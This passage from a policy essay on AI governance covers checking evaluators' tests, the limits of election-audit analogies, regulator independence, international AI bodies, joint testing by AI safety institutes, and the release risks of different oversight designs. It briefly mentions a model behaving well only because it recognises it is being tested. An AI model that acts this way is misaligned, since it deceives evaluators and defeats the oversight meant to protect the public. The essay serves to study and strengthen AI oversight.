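The second team cannot tell from old conversations whether the evaluator set up the test properly, so it should also repeat a random sample of tests, as the independent agency did with pollution readings in Gujarat. The results will not match exactly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If it completed a hacking task in 20 of 100 attempts, a second team might see about 10 to 30 successes by chance. A result of 60 would suggest that one team had made a mistake or tested a different version.

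Outsiders can check a model's version with a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. They would have to calculate it themselves, at the test and again at release, because a developer could report the old code for a new model. They would also need to check the tools and safeguards around the model, which the fingerprint does not cover.

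*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes similar records for AI systems that government agencies use. Each system would have a dossier on its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, and a large enough change to the model would require a new legal process. A similar rule for evaluators would require a new evaluation after such a change, so a company could not rely on a favourable report about an old version.

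Whoever stores the records could still alter or withhold them. Evaluators could deposit a fingerprint of each record with several other bodies on the day of the test, which would expose later changes without revealing dangerous content. A court or regulator would need the power to make the holder produce the record itself.

### Where the comparison with elections fails

If an election audit finds too many errors, officials can count every paper ballot to settle who won. There is no equivalent way to settle whether an AI model is safe. A second team could repeat every test and get the same results while missing the same danger, because neither team thought to test for it. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, repeating the test will give the same false result. Checking the record can show that an evaluator reported its tests honestly, but not that the tests were good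 enough.

Sampling also works well for elections because a wrong result requires many wrong ballots, whereas a single answer from an AI model may be enough to cause harm. If a model gives usable instructions for a pathogen once in 10,000 attempts, testers need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Random sampling suits common harms, such as help with fraud, better than rare catastrophic ones. Skilled testers who search deliberately for weaknesses will usually find more of the rare ones.

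### Who makes the final decision

Tests leave room for judgement, so evaluators may still disagree after checking each other's work. Someone then has to decide whether the model can be released. The local boards that certify American elections have little discretion, but an AI regulator would need much more, which would make it a more attractive target for companies and politicians.

An American regulator would be especially exposed to pressure from the president. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. According to Caputo, the ruling ended Congress's power to protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president. So the legal protection that *Asterisk*'s essay proposed for AI experts at the commission may no longer be possible. Congress could still require a regulator to answer an evaluator's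 objection publicly by a deadline, and let a court review the answer. A loyal appointee could still approve a dangerous model, but would have to give reasons that others could examine.

### The debate over one international body

Governments face the same choice internationally. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to compare one global AI organisation with many separate ones on six criteria.

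| Criterion | Which it favours | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures that might conflict with World Trade Organization rules |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Poorer countries and campaign groups struggle to attend many separate meetings |
| Slowness and brittleness | Many bodies | Trade talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, but 91 months among 125 from 1986 |
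| Breadth or depth | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to friendlier bodies, but campaigners also left a stalled forum and won a ban on landmines |
| Policy coordination | Depends on the design | One body can prevent conflicting rules, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves |

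Cihon and colleagues found arguments about capture both for and against having a single organisation. One organisation gives lobbyists a single place to go, but powerful countries and companies can afford to send people to every meeting of a scattered system, while smaller groups cannot.

They concluded that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". If it survived without achieving anything, governments might point to it as a reason not to create something better. They recommended watching whether the existing organisations contradicted each other, worked together and filled gaps, before deciding whether to centralise.

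Their warning is persuasive because international organisations are hard to reform or close. But they chose historical cases to illustrate the criteria, so the cases cannot show how often central bodies fail. They also argued that a scattered system would fail completely only if all its institutions failed at once. But if each institution covers a different AI danger, the failure of the one responsible for biological weapons could be enough for a catastrophe.

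More recent proposals mostly combine separate bodies with some shared structure. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) blames today's contradictory rules on governments' habit of treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. It treats some AI systems as a new centre of power alongside people, governments and businesses, and proposes dividing authority among many institutions that check one another, as in a federation. The argument is largely conceptual and assumes a liberal democracy, so it offers less guidance on how to handle a country that refuses to take part.

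The United Nations has centralised some of the work of assessing evidence. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which can report on risks but cannot order anyone to reduce them.

### Institutes that test together

National AI institutes began coordinating their work in November 2024, when they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests but remain independent.

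The American, British and Singaporean institutes began with a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1, partly to learn how differences in method affect results. A larger group then tested two models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people still had to check the AI judges' scores. In July 2025 the institutes moved on to agents, testing whether they would leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

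The language tests benefited from having many institutes, because no national team is likely to have fluent speakers of all ten languages. But joint tests are less independent than separate ones. If every institute translates the same set of questions, a danger missing from the original will be missing from all the translations. The institutes could share a small set of questions to reveal setup mistakes and write the rest separately.

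The network cannot order a company to act on what its members find. The first two exercises also used models that companies had already released, so they improved testing methods but could not stop a dangerous launch.

### Three designs compared

We can compare one regulator, five evaluators who report to one decider, and five regulators who each have a veto with a simple calculation. As in earlier examples, suppose each body that tests a model misses a danger 20 per cent of the time and objects to a safe model 10 per cent of the time, and each decider has a 20 per cent chance of ignoring objections because of capture or political pressure. The decider with five evaluators acts when at least two of them object.

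| | One regulator | Five evaluators, one decider | Five regulators, each with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model released, independent errors | 36% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Dangerous model released, if all tests share a 5% blind spot | 36% | 24% | 5% |
| Safe model blocked | 8% | 7% | 34% |
| Whom a company must win over to release a dangerous model | The regulator | The decider | All five regulators |
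| What a hostile government must control to block a safe model | The regulator | The decider | Any one regulator |
| Who could expose a bad decision | Outsiders, if they have access | The evaluators, if they can publish | The other regulators |
| Organisations that might leak secrets | One | Up to six | Five |

The single regulator does badly because it can either miss the danger or ignore it. Using five evaluators nearly removes the risk of missing the danger, but doesn't reduce the risk of ignoring it. Even a hundred evaluators could not bring the chance of a dangerous release below 20 per cent while one decider can ignore them all.

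Five regulators with vetoes look much safer, but they also block a third of safe models. Their safety advantage depends on every veto applying worldwide, and a government can usually block a model only in its own market. If a company needs only one approval to publish a model's weights for download, people everywhere can copy the model, and a dangerous one gets out 89 per cent of the time.

Adding a second decider to the five evaluators is a less drastic change. If either decider could block a model on the same evidence, the chance of a dangerous release would fall from 21 to 5 per cent with independent errors, or from 24 to 9 per cent with the shared blind spot. The chance of blocking a safe model would rise only from 7 to 8 per cent. A state regulator or a court might serve as the second decider. Another federal agency would add little if the president could dismiss the heads of both agencies.
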